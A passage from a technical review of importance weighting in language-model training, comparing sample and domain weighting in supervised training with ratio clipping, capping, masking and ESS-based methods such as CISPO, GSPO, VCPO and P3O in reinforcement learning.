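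The method raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.4% to 79.1%. To test the limit on the weights separately, Kumar and colleagues removed it, tried several scales for the exponential weights, and chose the best learning rate for each. The best result was about 1% worse than with the limit, which would cancel the gain. Accuracy also fell towards this level as they raised τ. They attribute the drop to large weights on outliers.

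The results with wrong labels are harder to interpret. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the method reached 88.9%, against 70.8% for ordinary training. But a mislabelled image with a high loss still gets at least as much weight as a correctly labelled one, because the limit can only bring their weights closer together. The limit alone therefore cannot explain why the method beats equal weights, though it may explain why it beats DRO without a limit.

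Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Take the Bull by the Horns*, applied similar weights to pretrained language models. They used a KL penalty of strength 10 instead of a cap, and trained for 100 more batches of ordinary web text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 then averaged 65.7 over six benchmarks, compared with 65.5 after the same extra training with equal weights. They varied the learning rate and the number of batches, but not the strength of the penalty.

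The strength of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the losses. Chen and colleagues give losses of 1.13 for a noisy list of references and 0.54 for an ordinary passage. At those values, the first would get 6% more weight than the second. If the losses were sums over a thousand tokens with the same averages, the difference would be about 590 and the first sample would get nearly all the weight.

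They also compared weighting with much harsher selection, keeping only a quarter of each batch when fine-tuning LLaMA-2 on Open-Platypus, a set of reasoning instructions. This reduces the ESS to a quarter as well.

| Training samples | Average score |
|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 63.2 |
| All, weighted with the KL penalty | 63.4 |
| Quarter with the highest losses | 61.2 |
| Next-highest quarter | 61.3 |
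| Quarter with the lowest losses | 60.5 |

All three selections scored about two or more points lower than equal weights, regardless of which samples they kept. This suggests that using so few samples was itself harmful. The effect was smaller on Alpaca, another instruction dataset, where the same selections scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points lower.

### Weighting individual samples in pretraining

Sow and colleagues extended loss-based weighting to pretraining from scratch. Their best method rescales the losses in each batch to run from −1 to 1, adds 1, and reduces anything above 1 to 1. Every sample then has a score s between 0 and 1, and all the samples in the upper half of the loss range have the same score. The weights are

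w_i = exp(s_i/r) / Σ exp(s_j/r)

The cap on s keeps the hardest samples from getting more weight than moderately hard ones. The temperature r limits the ratio between any two weights to exp(1/r), so at r = 1 the ESS is at least 79% of the batch size.

The theory behind the method requires every sample weight to be at most twice the uniform weight. The formula guarantees this for any batch only if r is above about 1.44, where exp(1/r) falls below 2. Sow and colleagues list r = 2 for their 7-billion-parameter model. When they measured its sample weights in batches of 128, the largest was usually around 0.01, or about 1.3 times the uniform weight. With a largest weight of that size, no single sample can dominate the batch, and the ESS must be at least about 100.

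A limit on the largest weight is not enough by itself. Under that limit alone, the same theory gives the best bound when the half of the samples with the highest losses get double weight and the rest get zero. The ESS would still be half the batch, but Sow and colleagues report that this weighting performs poorly, so they add a KL penalty, which keeps every sample in training.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average score over 19 benchmarks rose from 49.8 to 51.1. Most of that increase came from one benchmark, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the score rose from 50% to 69%. Without that benchmark, the average gain falls from 1.35 points to about 0.34. A 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on about 100 billion tokens, improved from 46.6 to 47.6 on average and did better on 11 of the 19 benchmarks.

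Sow and colleagues also varied the temperature, r. At r = 1, the results were close to those with equal weights. Lower values gave the easy samples less influence, but r = 0.2, which allows one sample to have 148 times the weight of another, sometimes made the model worse. They suggest that this setting wastes too much of the low-loss data. The test cannot separate this explanation from gradient noise, because lowering r reduces both the influence of easy samples and the ESS.

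*DataFlex* tested the method again in fine-tuning, using 100,000 instructions and batches of 8. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the method raised Mistral-7B's score from 39.4% with ordinary training on all the data to 42.9%, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 31.9% to 45.3%. Qwen3-14B scored 72.2% with the method and 69.5% with training on randomly selected data. These comparisons support the weighting method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of its cap or temperature.

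### Weighting whole domains

Some of the largest gains come from weighting whole domains. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. They kept the data the same and varied only the weight of the mathematics loss.

Doubling the weight of mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the MMLU score from 31.4% to 32.3%. Raising the weight further continued to improve mathematics but eventually reduced general knowledge. Most of these results come from single runs, so the small MMLU gain is less certain than the large GSM8K gain, but the weights clearly affected the final model.

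Giving an eighth of the data a weight of 2 yields an ESS fraction of about 92%, so the weights are far from concentrated. At a weight of 7, the highest tested, the fraction falls to about 44%. General knowledge declined at high weights, which could be because the gradients were noisier or because the training objective gave knowledge less importance.

To avoid searching for the best weight, Li and colleagues propose a rule called LARE, which sets each domain's weight in proportion to

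1 / √(average loss of the domain)

The square root flattens the weights as tempering with an exponent of one half does. LARE also averages each domain's loss over many updates, so one unusual batch doesn't change the weights much. It scales the weights to average 1 over the training tokens. In the experiment above, the weight of mathematics settled at about 2.4 times that of knowledge, and the scores were close to those with a fixed weight of 2.

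LARE gives less weight to domains with high losses, whereas Sow and colleagues give less weight to samples with low losses. Li and colleagues motivate LARE's rule using a simplified classification model with a few wrong labels, where they prove that the typical size of a noisy gradient grows as the square root of the loss. Dividing by that square root therefore makes the noise from different domains more equal. They do not present this result as a law for language models.

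In a longer run on 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code, LARE improved scores on all five benchmarks. GSM8K rose from 29.7% to 46.8%, and MMLU from 34.1% to 35.0%. The fixed-weight experiments show that moderate weights work better than very high ones, but they do not test whether the square root is the best way to limit the weights.

Doubling a domain's weight gives it the same expected contribution to the gradient as doubling its share of the batch, but with twice the noise variance. Sampling more mathematics avoids this extra noise but displaces knowledge samples. Li and colleagues found that doubling the mathematics weight, without changing the data, improved both the mathematics and knowledge scores at mixtures of 7 to 1 and 3 to 1.

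Domain weights can also concentrate when an algorithm learns them. Cao and colleagues tried their KL-penalised updates in continued pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, in place of an earlier method's rule for adjusting domain weights. They call this a preliminary exploration. Their rule also adds an extrapolation step, which anticipates the next change in the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

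## Why do weights concentrate in the reinforcement learning of language models?

The supervised experiments in the last section mostly used moderate, hand-chosen weights. In reinforcement learning, the weights depend on how much the model has changed since it generated its training data, so they can become extreme without anyone setting them that way.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. For each prompt, such as a mathematics problem, the model writes a group of responses, and a program scores them, for instance by checking final answers. The advantage of a response is its score minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative one. The updated model then writes the next responses. The update assumes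 that the responses come from the model being trained, but they usually come from a slightly different behaviour policy. The policy ratio is the importance weight that corrects for this difference.

### From token ratios to response ratios

Let c_t be the prompt together with the tokens before position t, and let y_t be the token at that position. The token's policy ratio is

ρ_t = π(y_t | c_t) / π_gen(y_t | c_t)

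where π is the current model and π_gen is the behaviour policy. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio of a response with T tokens is a product too:

w = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T

Small differences in token probability therefore compound. A 2,000-token response has a weight of 11, as in the running example, if its tokens are on average only 0.12% more probable under the current model than under the model that generated it.

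Suppose the log ratios of tokens are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that a typical token is about 2% more or less probable than before. Their variances add, so log w has a variance of 0.0004 T for a response of T tokens. Substituting this variance for m² in the rule for shifted normal distributions, exp(−m²), gives an effective sample size (ESS) fraction over responses of exp(−0.0004 T).

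| Response length in tokens | ESS fraction over responses | ESS fraction over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 99.96% |
| 2,000 | 45% | 99.96% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 99.96% |
| 30,000 | 0.0006% | 99.96% |

The last column does not change, because each token's ratio counts as a separate weight there. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, likewise note that response length does not by itself lower the ESS over tokens. Anyone who reports an ESS for such training should therefore state whether it is over tokens or whole responses.

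Theorists call this compounding the curse of the horizon. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, saw its effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using responses from a version ten updates old. They capped each response ratio at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than any other cap or mask they tried. The ESS over responses still declined and then collapsed. The model then moved sharply away from the behaviour policy, and its accuracy dropped.

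### What token ratios leave uncorrected

Most algorithms avoid the product by multiplying each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. With A for the advantage, the token contributes

ρ_t · A · ∇ log π(y_t | c_t)

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this is a first-order approximation to weighting by the response ratio. Write ρ_t = 1 + δ_t. If every δ_t is small,

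(1 + δ_1)(1 + δ_2) … (1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T

and differentiating the right-hand side gives the token-weighted gradient. The approximation drops every product of two or more δs. For 2,000 tokens with δ_t = 0.0001 each, the sum is 1.20 and the true product is 1.22. With δ_t = 0.001, the sum is 3 and the product is 7.4.

A token's ratio corrects for how likely the current model is to choose that token given the text before it, but not for how likely it is to have written that text. Suppose the current model is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to begin a solution with "Let". That token gets a weight of 2, but the tokens after it keep weights near 1, even though the current model would reach them twice as often. The first token's advantage still depends on how the behaviour policy finished the solution. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025)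 states that the token-weighted gradient matches the true gradient when the two policies coincide.

Using token ratios thus introduces some bias but avoids the extreme variance of response ratios. This tradeoff is worthwhile while the policies are close, but the bias grows as they diverge.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Let π_old be the behaviour policy's weights run in the training software. The ratio then splits exactly into two factors:

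ρ_t = [ π(y_t | c_t) / π_old(y_t | c_t) ] × [ π_old(y_t | c_t) / π_gen(y_t | c_t) ]

The first factor measures staleness, which is how much the model has changed since it generated the response. The second measures numerical error, which is the difference between two computations with the same model weights.

Reusing responses causes staleness even when generation and training take turns. Teams often generate one large batch, divide it into mini-batches and update the model after each, so the last mini-batch comes from a model several updates old. The AI company MiniMax made 16 updates per batch when training the model described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Asynchronous training adds to the staleness because it generates and trains at the same time, so that processors don't have to wait for the longest responses. In the system that Huang, Zhang and colleagues used, the model's parameters can change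 while it is still writing, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

Numerical error arises because teams generate responses with software built for speed and train with different software. In a blog post, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that two widely used programs can assign very different probabilities to the same token, even with the same model weights. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Many teams widen this gap by generating with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and training with 16-bit ones (BF16). MiniMax traced its gap mainly to the model's output layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

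Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, are especially vulnerable to weight concentration because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts a token passes through. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that in a 48-layer model, each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response. One remedy, Routing Replay, records which experts were used and reuses them during training.

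Some mismatches don't appear in the ratio. Fakoor and colleagues generated responses at altered temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more or less random, but their software recorded the probabilities as they were before the temperature change. Neither the ratios nor the ESS reflected the mismatch, and some of these runs collapsed.

Numerical error alone can make training fail. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four failed runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, some of which never reused responses. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested the correction on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with FP8 generation and one update per batch, so that the ratio contained only numerical error. Training was stable with token ratios capped at 5 and collapsed rapidly without the ratios. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless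 they used both PPO clipping and Routing Replay.

### Clipping, capping and masking the ratio

PPO clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the same rule with the group-based advantage described above. For each token it maximises

min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function moves a value outside the range to the nearest end of it. If A is positive and ρ_t exceeds 1 + ε, the expression no longer changes with ρ_t, so the token loses its gradient. The same happens if A is negative and ρ_t is below 1 − ε. The rule therefore stops the model from moving further in a direction in which it has already moved far enough.

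PPO's clipping sets no upper limit on the weights of tokens with a negative advantage, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues point out. If such a token has a ratio of 11, its gradient stays at 11 times the normal strength. Some training software sets a second limit, often 3, above which these tokens lose their gradient.

The upper limit on the ratio affects rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 90% can never have a ratio above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, while one that rises from 1% to 1.3% has a ratio of 1.3, which exceeds a limit of 1.2. In MiniMax's early experiments, clipping removed rare words such as "However" and "Wait" after the first update on each batch, so they contributed nothing to the later updates. These words often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning.

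MiniMax therefore replaced clipping with a cap, in a method called CISPO. Each token contributes

min(ρ_t, c) · A · ∇ log π(y_t | c_t)

and the program treats the capped ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. An extreme token keeps its gradient at reduced strength, in exchange for the bias that any cap introduces. In a comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a wider upper limit, in half as many training steps on a mathematics competition. MiniMax still used it for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

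Zheng, Lin and colleagues argue that keeping every token's gradient can make training unstable, and cite their own runs that collapsed without PPO clipping. But those runs removed clipping from a different algorithm and did not test CISPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another variant that applies no ratio to responses with positive rewards and caps the ratio at 1 for those with negative rewards. This cap supplies an upper limit that PPO clipping lacks when rewards are negative.

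Truncated importance sampling is the same kind of cap. Yao and colleagues introduced it to language-model training to correct numerical error, and the workshop paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it stabilises training even with very low-precision generation. A program can combine it with PPO clipping by giving each a separate factor of the ratio:

min(π_old / π_gen, c) · min( (π/π_old) A, clip(π/π_old, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

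The cap then limits the numerical error, and the clipping limits the staleness. This requires three sets of probabilities, which the documentation of verl, a widely used training library, calls the rollout, proximal and current policies.

Masking gives an extreme token or response zero weight. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a version by Liu and colleagues that computes one ratio per response and accepts or rejects the whole response. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 used a narrower rule, which the training library SWIFT also offers. It drops a response only if its advantage is negative and the average log difference between the two policies exceeds a threshold, so good responses stay in training however unusual they are.

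### Averaging the ratio over a response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the method of Zheng, Liu and colleagues, applies PPO clipping to one ratio per response, but first takes the T-th root:

s = w^(1/T) = exp( (log ρ_1 + … + log ρ_T) / T )

Raising a response's ratio to the power 1/T, where T is its length in tokens, is a form of tempering. For a response of 2,000 tokens, it turns a ratio of 11 into 1.0012. The clipping range must therefore be narrow, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004. The upper limit corresponds to an untempered ratio of 2.2 at 2,000 tokens and 55 at 10,000 tokens, so the ratio of a longer response can rise much further before clipping removes its gradient.

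The next table shows the weight each rule gives a token with a ratio of 11 in a 2,000-token response where every other ratio is 1.

| Rule | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 11 |
| GSPO, range 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 0 for the whole response | 1.0012 for the whole response |
| CISPO or truncated importance sampling, c = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Masking single tokens above 2 | 0 | 0 |

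Under GSPO, a single token can thus remove 1,999 ordinary ones from the update. In Zheng, Liu and colleagues' experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and did not need Routing Replay. They conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are very noisy. They also argue that a token ratio cannot correct a distribution when training has drawn only one token from it. That objection seems too strong, because the correction works on average over many contexts. Five months later, some of the same researchers also published a first-order argument that supports token ratios when the policies are close.

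GSPO's weights correct very little because they stay within a fraction of a percent of 1 unless the policies are far apart. Its benefit therefore probably comes from clipping, which drops some responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the weight and keeping the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, although the test was preliminary and covered one model.

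### Why a range set in advance can fail

A fixed clipping range treats a ratio the same way whether it is unusual or typical for the batch. If PPO clips ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 and the log ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, practically no token leaves the range. Clipping then has almost no effect, even though the ESS over responses of 10,000 tokens is only 2%. At a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of tokens fall outside the range. Half of these lose their gradient if the advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative, although the ESS over tokens is still 96%. A wider range would keep these gradients, but would also let the model move further from the behaviour policy when the ratios reflect real changes in the model.

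Fakoor and colleagues make this argument and give an example of the failure. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and FP8 generation, without a separate correction for numerical error. The average reward reached 0.54 at step 16 but was below 0.1 from step 27 onward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did not deteriorate under FP8 generation. They ran each setting only once, so the difference between the models could partly be chance.

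A single cap on the ratio may not suit every token in a batch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that numerical error acts like a shift in a token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and that the shift's size depends much less on the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 1% to 2.7%, a ratio of 2.7, but raises 90% only to 96%, a ratio of 1.07. A cap of 2 reduces only the first ratio, so most of the bias it introduces falls on tokens to which the model gave low probability. The paper caps the shift instead, which makes the cap on the ratio tighter for more probable tokens. Of the methods tested on three mixture-of-experts models, this one had the highest average score over five benchmarks.

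### When importance weighting stops working

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (October 2026) tracked the two parts of the mismatch, staleness and numerical error, through training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, for 40 steps of 512 responses each. They created staleness by generating every response with the initial model weights, and numerical error by generating responses with FP8. They ran each setting three times on the two smaller models and once on the largest.

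Their main measure is the KL divergence between the trained model and one trained on fresh responses. They divide it by the divergence between two models trained independently on fresh responses, so a value near 1 means the mismatch changed the model no more than ordinary randomness would.

On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the numerical error stayed near 0.02 per token in log probability throughout, while the error from staleness grew about a hundredfold. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that numerical error depends on where training has moved the model's parameters, and that smaller updates suppress it. Forty steps on small models cannot rule out that numerical error would grow in a longer run.

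Capping token ratios at 2 dealt well with the constant error. With FP8 generation, the 0.6-billion-parameter model ended at 0.74 times the random level and solved 43% of test problems, compared with 46.5% after training on fresh responses. Without the ratios, it reached 12.7 times the random level and solved 26%. But even this small error compounds over long responses, whose log ratios added up to about 8.9, or a factor of more than 7,000 in the response ratio, although no response exceeded 377 tokens.

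Staleness was harder to correct. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ESS over tokens fell below one half at step 11, and the trained model's deviation began to rise above the random level at the same step. The deviation was 1.4 times that level at step 10, 24 times at step 20, 152 times at step 30 and 115 times at step 40. By step 40 the model solved 0.5% of test problems, down from 33% before training, whereas training on fresh responses raised the figure to 58%.

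If the log ratios had been normally distributed, the ESS fraction would have fallen to one half later than it did. When log ratios are normal with mean μ, their variance must be −2μ for the ratios to average 1, so the ESS fraction is exp(2μ). This reaches one half at μ = −0.35, which would have happened at step 14. The ESS fraction actually reached one half when μ was only −0.15, where the formula gives 74%. A few tokens had much larger ratios than a normal distribution would predict, so the formula overestimated the ESS fraction.

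Li, Zhou and Lan explain the failure as a feedback loop. Stale responses bias the update, and the biased update moves the model further from the parameters that generate the responses, so the next responses are even more out of date. Accurate token ratios remove the part of the bias that drives this loop. As the ratios spread out, more of them exceed the cap, and the bias they had been correcting returns. On this account, numerical error did less damage because it does not grow with the updates.

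The ESS over tokens marked the limit. The ESS over responses must have been almost zero long before step 11, since an average log ratio of −0.15 per token adds up to −15 over a hundred tokens, a factor of about three million. Token weighting still worked for the first ten steps because it does not multiply the ratios together.

The threshold of one half may not apply to other models. The step-by-step match between the fall in ESS and the rise in deviation comes from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the same stale responses and capped ratios, the 8-billion-parameter model ended at 6 times the random level but still solved 51% of test problems, close to the 55% it solved with fresh responses.

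The experiments also show that a limit constrains only the mismatch that its ratio measures. The researchers' PPO runs compared the current model with the model just before each batch, rather than with the older model that had generated the responses. Clipping therefore limited movement within a batch but not the staleness that had already accumulated. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the deviation reached 699 times the random level with clipping and 534 times without it.

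A direct remedy is to replace the stale weights by copying the current model to the generating software whenever the ESS over tokens falls below one half. This reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's final deviation from 115 to 2.6 times the random level, although one of the three runs still collapsed. Li, Zhou and Lan also combined this rule with PPO clipping against the generating weights and a separate correction for numerical error. The combined method ended at 0.6 times the random level, solved 52% of test problems and copied the model only once per run, but each training step took about twice as long. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its deviation was 3.1 times the random level, compared with 6.2 for capped ratios alone, but it solved no more test problems.

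Without the copying, two of the three combined runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell below the untrained model's accuracy, even though their deviation, measured on text from the initial model, stayed at the random level. The trained models had moved towards tokens that the initial model almost never produced. Clipping and weighting could not correct this shift because they act only on tokens that the behaviour policy generates.

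## Do limits that respond to measured concentration stabilise reinforcement learning?

Li, Zhou and Lan's rule responds to a measurement instead of applying a limit fixed in advance. It copies the current model to the generating software whenever the effective sample size (ESS) falls below one half. Other recent methods measure the ratios during training and adjust the weights or the step size in response. These methods mostly did better than fixed rules in their developers' experiments, but few of the experiments show that responding to the measurement caused the improvement.

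### Smaller steps when the ESS falls

A run by Huang and colleagues with ten updates of staleness collapsed despite a cap of 8 on response ratios, and they designed Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO) to prevent such failures. In both that run and a smaller model trained on school mathematics at a staleness of twelve, ESS fell before KL divergence from the behaviour policy rose and before reward and accuracy dropped.

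They reason that a batch with a low ESS is as noisy as a much smaller batch, so it should have a smaller batch's learning rate. For optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, a common rule sets the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. VCPO puts the ESS in place of the batch size:

η_eff = η · √( ESS fraction of this batch / ESS fraction in on-policy training )

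The denominator is a constant taken from the first step or steps of an on-policy run, because numerical error can lower the ESS even without staleness. The running example's weights have an ESS fraction of 31%, so a batch with those weights gets 55% of the usual learning rate if the constant is 1. VCPO still caps response ratios at 8, but it computes the ESS from the uncapped ratios, so the cap does not affect the measured concentration.

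VCPO also changes the baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward to get the advantage. Let w be a response's weight, R its reward and g the gradient of its log probability. With exact weights, w g averages zero, so subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The best b therefore minimises

E[ w² (R − b)² ‖g‖² ]

and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

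b = E[ w² ‖g‖² R ] / E[ w² ‖g‖² ]

Suppose that the ten responses in a batch have gradients of equal length. The only correct one has reward 1 and a weight of 11, and the others have reward 0 and a weight of 1. With the average reward of 0.1 as the baseline, the correct response has a weighted advantage of 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, and each of the others has −0.1. Ignoring the cap, VCPO's baseline is 121/130, or 0.93, and the weighted advantages become 0.76 and −0.93. The correct response no longer dominates, although its weight is the same. In practice, VCPO does change the average gradient somewhat, because it caps the weights and estimates the baseline from the same batch.

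The baseline requires the gradient length of every response. Huang and colleagues obtain these lengths in a single backward pass, which makes each training step 19% longer. They compared VCPO with synchronous training, in which generation and training take turns:

| Task | Staleness limit for VCPO | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
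| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The last row shows the reported 2.5-fold speed-up, which comes from asynchronous generation and from stopping after 220 steps instead of 300. VCPO contributed by keeping the asynchronous run stable, since training with capped response ratios alone collapsed at the same staleness. VCPO also remained stable at a staleness of 128, although staleness above ten brought no further speed-up.

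An ablation on MATH-500 tested the ESS step-size rule and the new baseline separately. Adding either one to capped ratios improved stability and accuracy, and adding both worked best. This is direct evidence for the ESS rule, but it comes from one model and one task.

Huang and colleagues also tried a constant learning rate one tenth as high. It made training more stable, but learning was slower and the final accuracy lower than with VCPO. This does not show whether the timing of VCPO's reductions matters, because a moderately lower constant rate might have worked just as well.

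Most rival methods failed in the VCPO paper's test on school mathematics at a staleness of twelve. The test used older GPUs with larger numerical errors to create a worst case. The paper reports that VCPO was also more stable in its other checks.

### A cap equal to the ESS fraction

Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola introduced P3O in 2019 for video games and simulated robots, where it capped the weights of replayed data only. In 2026, Fakoor and colleagues adapted it to language models. Numerical error can affect even fresh responses there, so the new version caps every token. Let e be the ESS fraction over the tokens that the program processes together. Each token's gradient gets the weight

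min(ρ_t, e)

and the loss also includes a penalty of (1 − e) times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. When every ratio is 1, e is also 1 and the gradient is the same as GRPO's. As the ratios spread out, the cap tightens and the penalty grows.

This cap is strict, because e cannot exceed 1 while the ratios average about 1. In the running example, e is 0.31 and all ten tokens' weights exceed it, so each is reduced to 0.31. The heavy token's share falls from 55% to 10%, and no importance correction remains. P3O therefore relies heavily on the KL penalty to keep the model close to the behaviour policy.

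The penalty can create a new kind of concentration. Fakoor and colleagues estimate it from the sampled token alone, as log ρ_t + 1/ρ_t − 1, which contributes the token's log-probability gradient multiplied by

(1 − e)(1 − 1/ρ_t)

For e = 0.9 and a ratio of 0.01, this factor is −9.9, while the token's weight in the main term is 0.01. Tokens that have become very improbable can therefore dominate the update. Fakoor and colleagues acknowledge that the cap does not bound a token's whole gradient.

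P3O's clearest success came in the experiment with FP8 generation in which GRPO collapsed. P3O peaked at almost the same reward as GRPO, 0.55, and stayed above 0.49 until the run ended at step 35. At step 15, both methods had an average accuracy of about 22% on five mathematics benchmarks. By step 30, P3O had reached 23% and GRPO had fallen to 1%, below the untrained model's 10%.

Both runs ended while the learning rate was still rising, so they do not show whether P3O would have stayed stable. A constant cap on token ratios handled FP8 error well in Li, Zhou and Lan's smaller models. Such a cap might also have prevented GRPO's collapse, but Fakoor and colleagues did not test one in this experiment.

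Their asynchronous experiment comes closer to that test, because the GRPO baseline there amounted to capping token ratios at 5. The baseline was ahead in the middle of training, but P3O led at 22 of the last 23 steps and finished with a reward of 0.61, compared with 0.51 for the baseline. The KL penalty may account for some of this difference.

All of these results come from single runs, and GRPO could match P3O when its clipping range was well chosen. On a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO's average reward over the last five steps was 0.20 with ε = 0.2. With ε = 0.6 it was 0.51, the same as P3O's. When answers were limited to 16,384 tokens, GRPO with ε = 0.6 scored higher than P3O on all five benchmarks, although the untrained model scored higher than both. P3O's advantage in this experiment was that it didn't require a search for the right clipping range.

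The temperature experiments show that P3O cannot detect every cause of collapse. When Fakoor and colleagues generated responses at a temperature of 1.2, GRPO collapsed after step 21 but P3O did not. At 0.6, both reached their highest reward at step 13 and then collapsed.

The recorded probabilities ignored the temperature. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.6, it picks the second token only 2.5% of the time, so that token's correct weight is 4 and the true ESS fraction is 81%. If the current model still gives the same probabilities, both recorded ratios are 1, so P3O calculates an ESS fraction of 100% and does nothing.

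Fakoor and colleagues also tested a version of P3O with a second ESS fraction, measured relative to the model at the start of each iteration. At a temperature of 1.2, this version's reward fell to 0.01 by step 24, while ordinary P3O remained stable. They did not find the cause.

### Masking tokens or changing the denominator

M2PO, a method by Zheng, Zhao and Chen, computes (log ρ_t)² for each token and masks the tokens with the largest values until the average over the rest falls below a threshold (described in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026). They recommend a threshold of 0.04. If the log ratios are normally distributed around a value near zero, this threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 and an ESS fraction over tokens of about 96%.

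The squared logarithm is the same for a ratio of 1/11 as for a ratio of 11, although only the larger ratio can dominate an update. In the running example, the squared logarithms average 0.57, and the average falls to zero when M2PO masks the heavy token.

If most tokens have drifted, the same threshold can remove most of the batch. Huang and colleagues saw this when they tried M2PO at a staleness of twelve. The share of tokens it kept fluctuated widely and sometimes fell almost to zero, while the KL divergence spiked and accuracy dropped. They suspect their system was harder for M2PO because it mixed responses of different ages, whereas the original experiments seem to have used a constant delay.

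M2PO did better in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which calls it a strong baseline. The paper's own method, MinPRO, beat M2PO by only 1.4 points on average in a test with stale data.

Group Expectation Policy Optimization (GEPO) changes the denominator of the ratio instead. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEPO*, wanted to prevent a tiny behaviour-policy probability from producing a huge weight. Let p_i be the current model's probability of response i, and q_i the behaviour policy's. In place of p_i/q_i, GEPO uses

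w_i = p_i / ( Σ q_j² / Σ q_j )

where the sums cover all the responses to the same prompt. The denominator is an average of the behaviour policy's probabilities that counts probable responses more.

Suppose the behaviour policy generated two responses with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.011 and 0.1. Their ordinary weights are 11 and 1, but GEPO gives them 0.11 and 1.01, so the response that has become eleven times as probable counts for much less than the other one. Even when the policies are identical, and the ordinary weights would both be 1, GEPO's weights are 0.01 and 1.01. GEPO therefore gives more weight to probable responses and does not correct the mismatch between the policies.

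Zhang and colleagues prove that GEPO lowers the variance of the weights by at least exp(KL) − C, where C is a constant, but for long responses C must be so large that the theorem does not guarantee any reduction in practice. Suppose the behaviour policy gives N possible responses equal probability. GEPO's denominator then equals each response's own probability, so its weights are the ordinary ones and the variance does not fall. Since exp(KL) can be as large as N, C must be at least N to cover this case, and N is extremely large for responses of thousands of tokens.

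The main test of GEPO used an 8-billion-parameter model and simulated network delays of up to 64 updates. GEPO's average over four benchmarks peaked at 62.6% and ended at 60.8%, while GSPO's fell from 58.4% to 46.4%. GRPO was stable but lower, ending at 55.8%. GEPO also beat GRPO by 3.2 points without any delay, so staleness does not explain all of its advantage. At the longest delay, GEPO's KL divergence spiked near step 800 and its accuracy dipped around step 900.

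### Tempering each group of responses

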